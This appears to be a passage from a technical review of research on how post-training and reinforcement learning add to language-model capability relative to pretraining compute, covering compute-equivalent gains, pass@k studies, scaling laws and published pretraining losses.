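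In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate a trend from the survey's results. They wanted to know how much more capable a model could become after its parameters were released or stolen, since anyone holding them could keep adding new techniques. They first guessed each gain's value on an "average task". For WebGPT, a model that learned to use a web browser, they multiplied a factor of 20 on question answering by two fifths, giving 8.

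They then gave each technique an exponent between 0 and 1 for how well it combines with earlier ones in its family. Chain of thought, for instance, has a gain of 3 and an exponent of 0.5, so on top of the factor of 26 from solved examples it gives

26 × 3^0.5 ≈ 45

To combine the five families, they ranked the totals from highest to lowest and discounted each one more than the last:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13

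The survey's totals for late 2023 were 169 for data, 161 for solution selection, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula combines these into about 45,000, whereas multiplying all five would give about 860 million. The assumption about how gains combine therefore affects the result far more than any single estimate.

The estimated trend is about a tenfold gain per year, using a constant of 0.6 in the formula. Changing the constant to 0.3 gives about a fourfold gain per year, and changing it to 0.8 gives about fortyfold. Lifland and colleagues call the constant arbitrary and ask readers not to take the slope too seriously. They also did not hold the compute used per answer fixed, so part of the trend reflects people using more of it.

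They had one data point on whether gains multiply. On HotpotQA, a test whose questions require combining facts from several documents, they credited the scaffolding method ReAct with a factor of 4 and LATS with a factor of 400. The product of these is 1,600, and they calculated about 1,850 for the two methods together. This surprised them because they had expected LATS to make ReAct redundant. But they derived the factor of 400 from a 39-point lead, and Davidson and colleagues had obtained the same 39 points by comparing LATS with ReAct rather than with a plain model. If the 39 points do measure LATS's lead over ReAct, the factor of 400 already assumes ReAct as the starting point, and the close match is weak evidence that independent gains multiply.

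Post-training gains must also have a limit. Lifland and colleagues doubt that any amount of post-training could make GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. By the end of the project, they concluded that the compute-equivalent gain has "serious flaws" and tentatively recommended that future work forecast benchmark scores directly.

### Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning training

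The survey predates reasoning models. Anson Ho and Arden Berg applied the same measure to them in August 2025, in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, used it to estimate the compute needed to match a reasoning model's score, and divided that by the training compute of its probable base model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain from GPT-4o to o1 was equivalent to increasing training compute about 9 times.

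They repeated the exercise on two mathematics benchmarks and with Anthropic's models, assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models most likely used less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts.

But reasoning models also write much more before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without its "extended thinking", so Ho and Berg could separate the effect of the training from that of thinking for longer. The two contributed about equally to the tenfold gain, and because the factors multiply, each accounts for a little over threefold. Reasoning training alone was therefore worth roughly as much as tripling the pretraining compute, while using at most a fifth more compute. Even the threefold figure may include some benefit from longer answers,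 since Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking still wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Extended thinking multiplied that number by another 10 to 20, and the user pays for those tokens with every question.

Reasoning training helped on a wider range of tests than most of the techniques in the earlier survey. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. Creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken were among the tasks that barely benefited. But benchmarks tend to have answers that are easy to check, which also makes a task suitable for this kind of training, so the sample probably exaggerates how widely the training helps.

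One of the acknowledged errors instead makes the estimated gain too low. Newer GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve is steeper than compute alone would make it. The steeper curve implies that a model would need less extra compute to reach the reasoning model's score.

There seems to be no comparable estimate from 2026. That February, Ho reviewed the literature for Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and listed three figures for post-training: one from the 2023 survey, his own tenfold estimate with Berg, and a threefold gain per year from Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic called its figure informal and did not explain it. Ho concluded that developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to work out a reliable trend. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its work on the subject, has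 entries up to September 2026 but no newer conversion of gains into training compute.

The closest study to an update, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), measures the speed of progress instead of compute. It found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. This held for the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics benchmarks and the length of tasks that models can complete, but not for WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. The report does not convert the acceleration into training compute or give its cost. The tenfold estimate thus describes the first reasoning models, when the extra training was cheap, and may not apply to the much larger post-training runs of 2026.

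### How far to trust the numbers

Davidson and colleagues anticipated most of the objections to their measure, and their answers vary in strength.

They deal with the narrowness of the gains mainly by reporting each benchmark separately, and they warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute. Later evidence supports the warning. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 7,000 models and estimated, for each level of pretraining compute, the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed. Base models were already close to that score on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but were far below it on hard mathematics problems and instruction following. Any compute-equivalent gain must therefore be close to 1 on knowledge tasks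 and could be very large on mathematics and instruction following.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a boundary fitted to older models still worked for newer ones on four of their six benchmarks, while the boundary for mathematics kept rising. A conversion factor for mathematics may therefore be out of date within a year.

A more serious problem is that several of the survey's estimates use scaling curves from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training data for its size, so the gains look too big. Davidson and colleagues acknowledged this and made a second estimate for chain-of-thought prompting, using Anthropic models that were probably better trained. The original estimate was over 9 on several tests, while the new ones were between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight data sets. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, which made the calculation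 meaningless. The tasks were also less mathematical than in the original study, so the difference in model training doesn't explain the whole drop. Still, the check shows how much an estimate can depend on the choice of models and tests.

Extending a fitted line too far makes the estimates less plausible. For Minerva, a straight-line fit gives a gain equivalent to 5 times the training compute on one set of school mathematics problems and 1,700 times on a harder set. When Minerva also writes many solutions and submits the most common answer, the estimate for the harder set rises to 1.2 million times. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high and conclude that the straight line does not describe how scores rise. Very large gains also imply a comparison with models that nobody could build, because there isn't enough text to pretrain them.

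Davidson and colleagues' weakest answer concerns selection bias. They acknowledge that researchers publish techniques that work, test them on benchmarks where they work well, and are more likely to include a comparison with a larger model when it makes their technique look good. They still trust the overall pattern, but averaging removes only random errors, and these errors mostly inflate the estimates. Undertrained comparison models and the rule of keeping the highest pair inflate them further. Using lower bounds reduces the estimates, but probably not enough to cancel out these biases.

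The best remedy is a controlled experiment, and one now exists for text retrieval. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) gave models access to standard pretraining data sets while they answered questions. This improved MMLU results about as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining compute would. That is well below the survey's highest figure for retrieval, 43, which came from predicting text that closely resembled passages in the database. The gain is still substantial, at the bottom of the survey's typical range of 5 to 30.

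The most important objection for the economics is that the compute-equivalent gain may change with the size of the base model. Suppose a plain model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 50% and gains 20 points with every tenfold increase in compute. With post-training, it scores 60% and gains 30 points per tenfold increase. The compute-equivalent gain is then 10^(10/20), or 3.2, at 10^24 FLOP, but 10 at 10^25 FLOP. The factor also depends on the developer's goal. At 10^24 FLOP, post-training improves the model as much as 3.2 times the training compute would, but a developer who only wants to match the plain model's 50% can cut compute by a factor of just 2.2.

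Davidson and colleagues avoid the issue by limiting each estimate to the scale at which the original researchers measured it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces the single factor with a function of compute. Its clearest example is a pretraining change, the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer that language models use today. According to Epoch AI, this switch was worth a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

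The evidence is mixed on whether post-training helps larger models more. Chain-of-thought prompting usually does, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools at all. But Lifland and colleagues cite OpenAI as saying that GPT-4 gained less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 did. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggests that the type of training data matters. In that study, small models learned from records of human games and were then fine-tuned on puzzles. When the fine-tuning data contained only the correct moves, the larger models' chance of solving a puzzle within 16 attempts improved less. Adding written reasoning to the data gave better results at the larger sizes, especially on harder puzzles. If that pattern holds for language models, fine-tuning on bare answers partly makes up for a small base model, while training a model to reason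 most helps developers who already have a strong one.

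## Controlled experiments on reinforcement learning and pretraining

Released models differ in so many ways that researchers can rarely tell from their scores which stage of training produced a gain. A controlled experiment holds either pretraining or reinforcement learning fixed and varies the other. Since 2025, researchers have run many such experiments on reinforcement learning with problems whose answers can be checked. They have mostly used small models because few can afford to repeat a large pretraining run dozens of times.

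A developer can spend less on pretraining if reinforcement learning can give a weak base model new abilities, but someone has to pay for the pretraining first if reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable.

### One attempt or many

To tell these cases apart, researchers compare two scores. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. When a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

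chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second.

| Attempts at each problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 40% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
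| 128 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is the better choice for getting a good answer in one attempt, but the base model scores higher with 14 or more attempts because it can still occasionally solve the second problem.

A high pass@k has commercial value only if the user can identify the correct attempt. A programmer can do that with a thorough set of tests, but someone asking for legal advice usually can't. When correct attempts can be identified, reinforcement learning mainly reduces running costs. The base model takes ten attempts on average to solve the first problem, while the trained model takes 1.25.

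### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing of scores in real models. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained versions scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts. In one of the team's own runs, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

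The base models' success after many attempts could have come from lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the models solved. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Results were similar for code, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. The evidence is weaker for their further claim that the trained models' reasoning was already likely under the base model, which they tested on only two contest problems.

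The "tilt" formula for RLHF explains the rise in pass@1. But an ideal tilt would raise the chance of success on every problem, so the lost problems point to flaws in real training, which learns from only a few attempts and can crowd out a rare correct approach. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found the same losses across a range of trained models, with more questions losing a verified solution than gaining one.

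Even this pessimistic account leaves a lot of room for cheap gains. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement-learning algorithms, and with each one the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Better training could make the model solve many of the problems in that gap reliably, without more pretraining. The same seems to hold for recalling facts. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning made models much better at recalling facts within 64 attempts, but their lead over the versions without it narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256.

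Distillation, by contrast, gave a model new abilities. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1 beat its own base model however many attempts each was given. But those abilities came from a teacher model whose training someone else had paid for.

### Evidence that reinforcement learning adds ability

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the outcome. ProRL, a recipe published a month later, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps, which took 16,000 GPU-hours. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that the model found solution strategies its base model lacked and rivalled larger models on some benchmarks. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) point out in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that the improvement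 came on synthetic reasoning tasks where the base model had been weak.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) offers a way to reconcile ProRL with the earlier result. Early training concentrates on answers that already work, which can narrow the range of solvable problems, and prolonged training can then widen it. But the gains from prolonged training can also level off. When *BroRL* (2025) continued a ProRL-style run past 3,000 steps, the average mathematics score rose from 61.69 to 62.08 and then slipped down to 62.02. Raising the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512 restarted the gains, but each step took much more compute.

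Results also depend on the model and the test. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning did worse than its base model on AIME, a school mathematics contest, when both had many attempts at each problem. A 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts. Both trained models solved a wider range of logic puzzles, which are probably rare in pretraining text, than their base models did. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that the benefit of reinforcement learning on AIME shrank from 8.3% at 8 attempts to 1.2% at 128, but was still 5% on a coding benchmark at 128 attempts.

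AIME is a poor test at high k because every answer is a whole number below 1,000, so 128 random guesses would include the right one 12% of the time. Some of the base models' apparent catch-up on this contest may therefore come from guessing, but guessing can't explain the similar results that Yue and colleagues found on code.

A more direct test of new ability is whether a model learns to combine skills. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The models then handled problems with more numbers than they had practised on, and problems whose solutions had a different structure. But in *OMEGA* (2025), models that often scored above 69% on two separate mathematical skills mostly failed when a problem required both.

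*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests a reason for the disagreement. Reinforcement learning extended the model's skill to problems with three to five parts when supervised fine-tuning had included some two-part problems. Without those two-part problems, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part alone.

### The edge of competence

None of these studies controlled what the base models had seen in pretraining, so nobody could tell which abilities were new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue removed that uncertainty by making all the data themselves. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on synthetic word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve, then applied reinforcement learning on problems from one of four difficulty ranges.

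On problems within the pretraining range, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, as Yue and colleagues would expect. New ability appeared only when the model trained on problems just beyond that range, with 11 to 14 operations, which the researchers call the "edge of competence". This training raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42%. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations was less effective because the model almost never solved them.

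They also varied how much pretraining text came from an unfamiliar setting, such as a story about a school instead of a zoo. When the share was zero or 0.1%, reinforcement learning could not transfer the model's skills to that setting. When it was 1%, reinforcement learning could transfer them even to problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples from that setting were the simplest kind, with only two operations.

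The arithmetic of reinforcement learning explains why the edge matters. The usual algorithm compares each attempt with the average of its group, so a group in which every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, teaches the model nothing. Chen, Gao and Wu (2026), in *CoScale-RL*, give the chance that a group of n attempts contains both successes and failures:

useful share of groups = 1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

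With 16 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds 10% of the time learns from 81% of its groups of attempts. That share falls to 15% at a success rate of 1%, and to 1.6% at 0.1%. The weakest of these models would have to generate about fifty times as many attempts as the strongest to get the same number of useful groups. A poor base model therefore makes post-training expensive, whether or not it also limits the final performance.

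Chen, Gao and Wu tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on problems in combinatorics and probability. Reinforcement learning alone raised its accuracy on one problem set from 2.6% to 3.5% but lowered it on another from 24.7% to 20.8%. They then gave the model several worked solutions to each problem, some from a 32-billion-parameter model, and increased the number of attempts on difficult problems. Accuracy on the two sets rose to 14.2% and 40.7%. Accuracy on a test of general reasoning barely changed, from 6.0% to 6.8%.

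*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used only a little guidance from a teacher, on a few problems near the limit of what the model could solve. With that guidance, some groups of attempts that would all have failed included successes, and pass@256 improved more consistently than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Such guidance can replace some missing pretraining if a stronger model or a person can provide it.

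### How gains grow with reinforcement-learning compute

Khatri and colleagues measured what further reinforcement learning buys. Their study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including a single run of 100,000 hours on an 8-billion-parameter model. They found that the pass rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the pass rate before training, and R is the pass rate after spending compute C on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the long run closely predicted the pass rate over the other 50,000.

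Suppose a model starts at 30%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches half of its gain after 2,000 GPU-hours, on a curve with a steepness of 1. These numbers are invented, but the curve has the shape Khatri and colleagues describe.

| Total GPU-hours | Pass rate | Extra hours per point gained in this step |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 45.0% | 133 |
| 8,000 | 54.0% | 667 |
| 32,000 | 58.2% | about 5,700 |
| 128,000 | 59.5% | about 74,000 |

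The last points took more than 500 times as much compute as the first. Reinforcement learning will therefore appear very efficient in a study that covers only the early part of such a curve, and very inefficient in one that covers only the end. Epoch AI's tenfold estimate for the first reasoning models may describe the early part.

The ceiling depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, although the same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model with the best complete recipe. Longer answers and larger training batches also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress, so a developer who compares methods in short, cheap runs may choose the wrong one. Better methods can therefore produce further post-training gains after more computation has stopped helping.

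A better base model can also make reinforcement learning more effective. Khatri and colleagues applied their recipe to Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token. It had a far higher performance ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with one sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. That comparison excludes pretraining, so it doesn't show that training a large model from scratch would have been cheaper. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found a similar advantage across models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models learned more from the same compute and the same data, although this advantage levelled off with size.

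These ceilings apply to a fixed model, a fixed set of training problems and the average pass rate on similar problems. They are not direct evidence about pass@k or other kinds of tasks. Researchers also have to vary the pretraining to learn how it changes the curve.

### A joint law from chess

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses chess to study pretraining and reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the game because they could control all the training data and check every move. Each move is written as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81. The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games drawn from a collection of 54 billion tokens, fine-tuned them on puzzles, and then trained them on more puzzles with reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 only if every move in the solution was right.

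The main experiment covers 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, using models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. The researchers counted the usual eight operations per parameter for writing a token and learning from it, plus two for a second copy of the model that keeps reinforcement learning from drifting too far.

Most of the runs were too short to approach a ceiling, so the researchers fitted a straight line to the rising part of each curve. Their joint law is

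R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

where R is pass@1 after reinforcement learning with compute C, L the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_ref a fixed reference amount of 10^20 FLOP. The first term, f(L), is the score at the reference amount, and it rises as pretraining loss falls. The second factor, g(N, T), is the number of points that each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute adds.

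Pretraining therefore affects both the score at a given amount of reinforcement learning and the gain from adding more. A lower loss goes with a higher score at any given amount of reinforcement learning, and ranking the models from lowest to highest loss almost perfectly matched ranking them from highest to lowest final score (a correlation of −0.99 at the reference amount). Across refits that each left out one model size, ten times as many pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points.

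The ceiling also seems to depend on pretraining. Only the 20-million-parameter runs lasted long enough to estimate it. Those estimates ranged from 12% to 47%, and the better-pretrained versions had the highest ceilings.

The researchers then studied how to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For the 20-million-parameter model, the share that went to reinforcement learning in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. To cover sizes they had not trained, they combined the joint law with a standard formula for pretraining loss and searched through about 400 ways of splitting each budget. The best share for reinforcement learning was about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice, and about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model does. At small budgets, extra compute is better used for pretraining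 because reinforcement learning achieves little with a weak base model. As the budget grows, the returns to pretraining diminish, and the better base model gains more from reinforcement learning.

These shares maximise pass@1. On pass@16, reinforcement learning did little for the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse, so more pretraining was often the better use of the same compute. Reinforcement learning had this limited effect because, on easy puzzles, it mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. A single training run can therefore provide evidence for both sides of the dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates new ability.

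The experiment offers little support for extrapolating reinforcement learning's rising share of compute to frontier models. Simply continuing the trend from 20% to 28% would give reinforcement learning about half of all compute at a trillion parameters, but the search stopped at 10^21 FLOP, about a three-hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-3. When the researchers refitted the law without the 680-million-parameter runs and used it to predict them, the typical error was 4.8 percentage points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 for the smaller sizes. The straight line must also bend eventually, as Khatri and colleagues' curves do.

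Chess leaves out much of what makes language models expensive, including world knowledge, long tasks and answers that are hard to grade. The share is also measured in FLOP, and the share of money might be quite different because chip time per FLOP can differ a good deal between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Quite different splits gave nearly the same predicted score, so the best split matters less than its exact figure suggests.

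The researchers also tested part of the law on a language model. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and applied the same reinforcement learning to versions saved along the way. Longer pretraining again led to higher final scores and steeper gains. These results support the claim that gains from reinforcement learning depend on pretraining, but the researchers tested only one model size, so they could not determine the best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning for language models.

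### Pretraining data and model size

More pretraining can mean a larger model or more suitable text, and these affect reinforcement learning differently. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematical, and tried reinforcement learning at many points during pretraining. In successful runs, reinforcement learning after only 4 billion tokens raised pass@1 on grade-school mathematics from about 2% to about 18%, but some runs from such early versions did not improve at all.

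Scores on competition problems were harder to improve, so the team pretrained two new models. One had 4 billion parameters and used the same text as the original. The other had 1 billion parameters and used the same text plus 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning. The larger model scored higher than the original both before and after reinforcement learning, but its gain from reinforcement learning was no bigger. The model trained on the extra text gained substantially more.

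Training on the extra text also required less compute, about 6 × 10^19 FLOP by the six-operations rule, while the larger model needed an extra 9 × 10^20, or 15 times as much. This agrees with the chess result that the amount of pretraining text affects the response to reinforcement learning more than model size does. But the team measured the benefit of mathematical text on mathematics. A developer who wants gains in law or medicine would presumably need different text, whereas a larger model may help with all these subjects.

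Bansal and colleagues also attribute the lost problems that Yue and colleagues saw to supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. In their own experiments, reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while pass@32 fell slightly when supervised fine-tuning came first. Fine-tuning can't fully explain the losses, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments also started directly from base models. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, however, because Yue and colleagues' base models were trained on far more text and often overtook the reinforcement-trained models only after more than 32 attempts.

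### How far one stage can replace the other

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if more of one raises the return on the other. Pretraining and reinforcement learning can be both. Under the joint law, a developer can reach a given score with a weaker base model and more reinforcement learning, but each further unit of reinforcement learning adds more when the base model is better.

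The amount of reinforcement learning a model needs to match a stronger one rises quickly with the gap between their scores. In an invented example, model A scores 20% at a reference amount of reinforcement learning and gains 3 points from each tenfold increase. To match a model that scores 21% at the reference amount, A needs 10^(1/3), or about 2.2, times as much reinforcement learning, which is good value if that stage is a small part of the budget. To match one that scores 30%, A needs 10^(10/3), or about 2,150, times as much, and it would probably stop improving before it got there.

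The experiments are therefore evidence that reinforcement learning can cheaply substitute for pretraining when the capability gap is small, the tasks are checkable, the model is judged on single attempts, and the base model already succeeds occasionally. Beyond those conditions, the two are mainly complements. None of these experiments shows reinforcement learning alone making a weak base model equal to a much stronger one across many tasks. They also don't test the largest runs of 2026, in which models practise long tasks with tools and may learn things that short mathematics problems never require.

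Zhang, Neubig and Yue also compared the two kinds of training under one fixed budget. They added a stage of mid-training, in which the model keeps predicting text, but the text resembles the problems it will later practise. Mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. For problems just beyond the pretraining range, using a fifth of the budget for reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt results. A share of about four fifths worked best on the hardest problems, with the rest still going to mid-training.

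## What released models show when pretraining is held fixed

The models in the controlled experiments were far smaller than any that a leading laboratory sells. Released models are the right size, but their developers rarely disclose how they trained them. To hold pretraining fixed, an outsider has to guess which models share a base model or find a published measure of how good each base model was. OpenAI and Anthropic published such a measure, the pretraining losses of their past models, in November and December 2026.

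### GPT-4o and o1

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and the full version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, that December. Epoch AI found that o1-high, which is o1 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 77% on the PhD-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On MATH Level 5, the hardest part of a collection of competition problems, o1-high scored 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%.

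Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and that the same compute spent on further pretraining would have left the scores almost unchanged. The second claim is easy to check roughly. If a tenfold increase in training compute added 20 points, a 10% increase would add

20 × log₁₀(1.1) ≈ 0.8 points

The benchmark scores are the only measurements in this comparison. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute o1 took or confirmed that it started from GPT-4o, and Epoch AI calls its assumptions about both best guesses. The guess about the base model now has some support, because OpenAI's loss figures for GPT-4o and o1 are almost identical, at 0.904. Separately pretrained models could match that closely, but only by coincidence.

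DeepSeek published both R1-Zero and its base model, so the gain from post-training can be measured directly. Epoch AI reports that R1-Zero scored 10% on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. That training took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, which is still small for a 61-point gain but a much larger share than InstructGPT's 2%.

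The share was also rising quickly. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that reasoning-training compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, and pretraining compute four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that started at 10% of pretraining compute would catch up in well under a year. The GPT-4o comparison therefore shows how much compute the first large gain from reasoning training took, when laboratories had only begun to scale it.

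### The loss figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published losses for OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If these are natural logarithms per token, as in Raschka's explanation, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and the recent model about 47%. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its loss. We can therefore use loss to find models whose base models were about equally good, and attribute the difference in their scores to something other than the base model.

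Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's losses since Claude 1. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the charts, gives 0.313 for Claude 1, 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for the strongest model Anthropic uses internally. Each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves are comparable, as *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports. Anthropic's numbers are far lower than OpenAI's, but this doesn't mean Claude predicts text better.

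Two models with the same loss may also have cost very different amounts to pretrain, because better methods make a given loss cheaper to reach. Raschka wished OpenAI had plotted the losses against training FLOP, but neither company has done so. Anthropic says most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each.

Equal loss also doesn't guarantee equally good base models. Kaplan points out that changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or adding a second training objective, can worsen the loss without harming the finished model. Small differences in loss between models trained with different recipes are probably not worth interpreting.

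### Equal losses and unequal scores

Kaplan compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, so comparisons between the companies are unreliable. As a check, the last column below gives the public scores and margins of error from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

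| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own scale) | Anthropic's version of the index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 (fixed by definition) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 (129.0–139.1) |
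| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 (138.1–143.5) |

The two versions of the index differ by little more than two points on any of these models, and they rank the models in the same order. (Epoch AI scored several releases of GPT-4o, and the table uses the first. The later ones are up to 1.5 points higher.)

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and o3 in April. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model, but o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index and almost 10 points higher on Epoch AI's, where the margins of error do not overlap. The larger pretraining run did help GPT-4.5, which scored 10 points above GPT-4o on Anthropic's index without reasoning training. But o1 had already gained 15.5 points over GPT-4o with no measurable change in loss, and o3 gained 22.

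The comparison sets GPT-4.5, a stronger base without reasoning training, against o3, a weaker base with it, so it doesn't show that OpenAI wasted its money on GPT-4.5's pretraining. OpenAI never released GPT-4.5 with o3's post-training, so we don't know how that model would have scored. If the joint law from the chess experiments holds at this scale, the combined model would have beaten o3 by more than GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o.

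The three Claude models are easier to interpret because their losses are equal to three decimal places. This fits Epoch AI's earlier assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with further training. Claude 3.6 is the common name for the October 2024 update of 3.5. It had no extended thinking, and its gain of 3 to 4 points is within the margin of error. Claude 3.7, which did have extended thinking, gained another 7.5 points. From June 2024 to February 2025, Anthropic improved its model by more than 10 points while the loss stayed the same.

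Mowshowitz notes that the loss barely changed between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scored 125.8 at its release in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in December 2025, a gain of 26 points, or about 9.5 a year. However, comparing losses may miss some improvement in pretraining, because OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer on average, each one is harder to predict, so an improved model could show the same loss per token.

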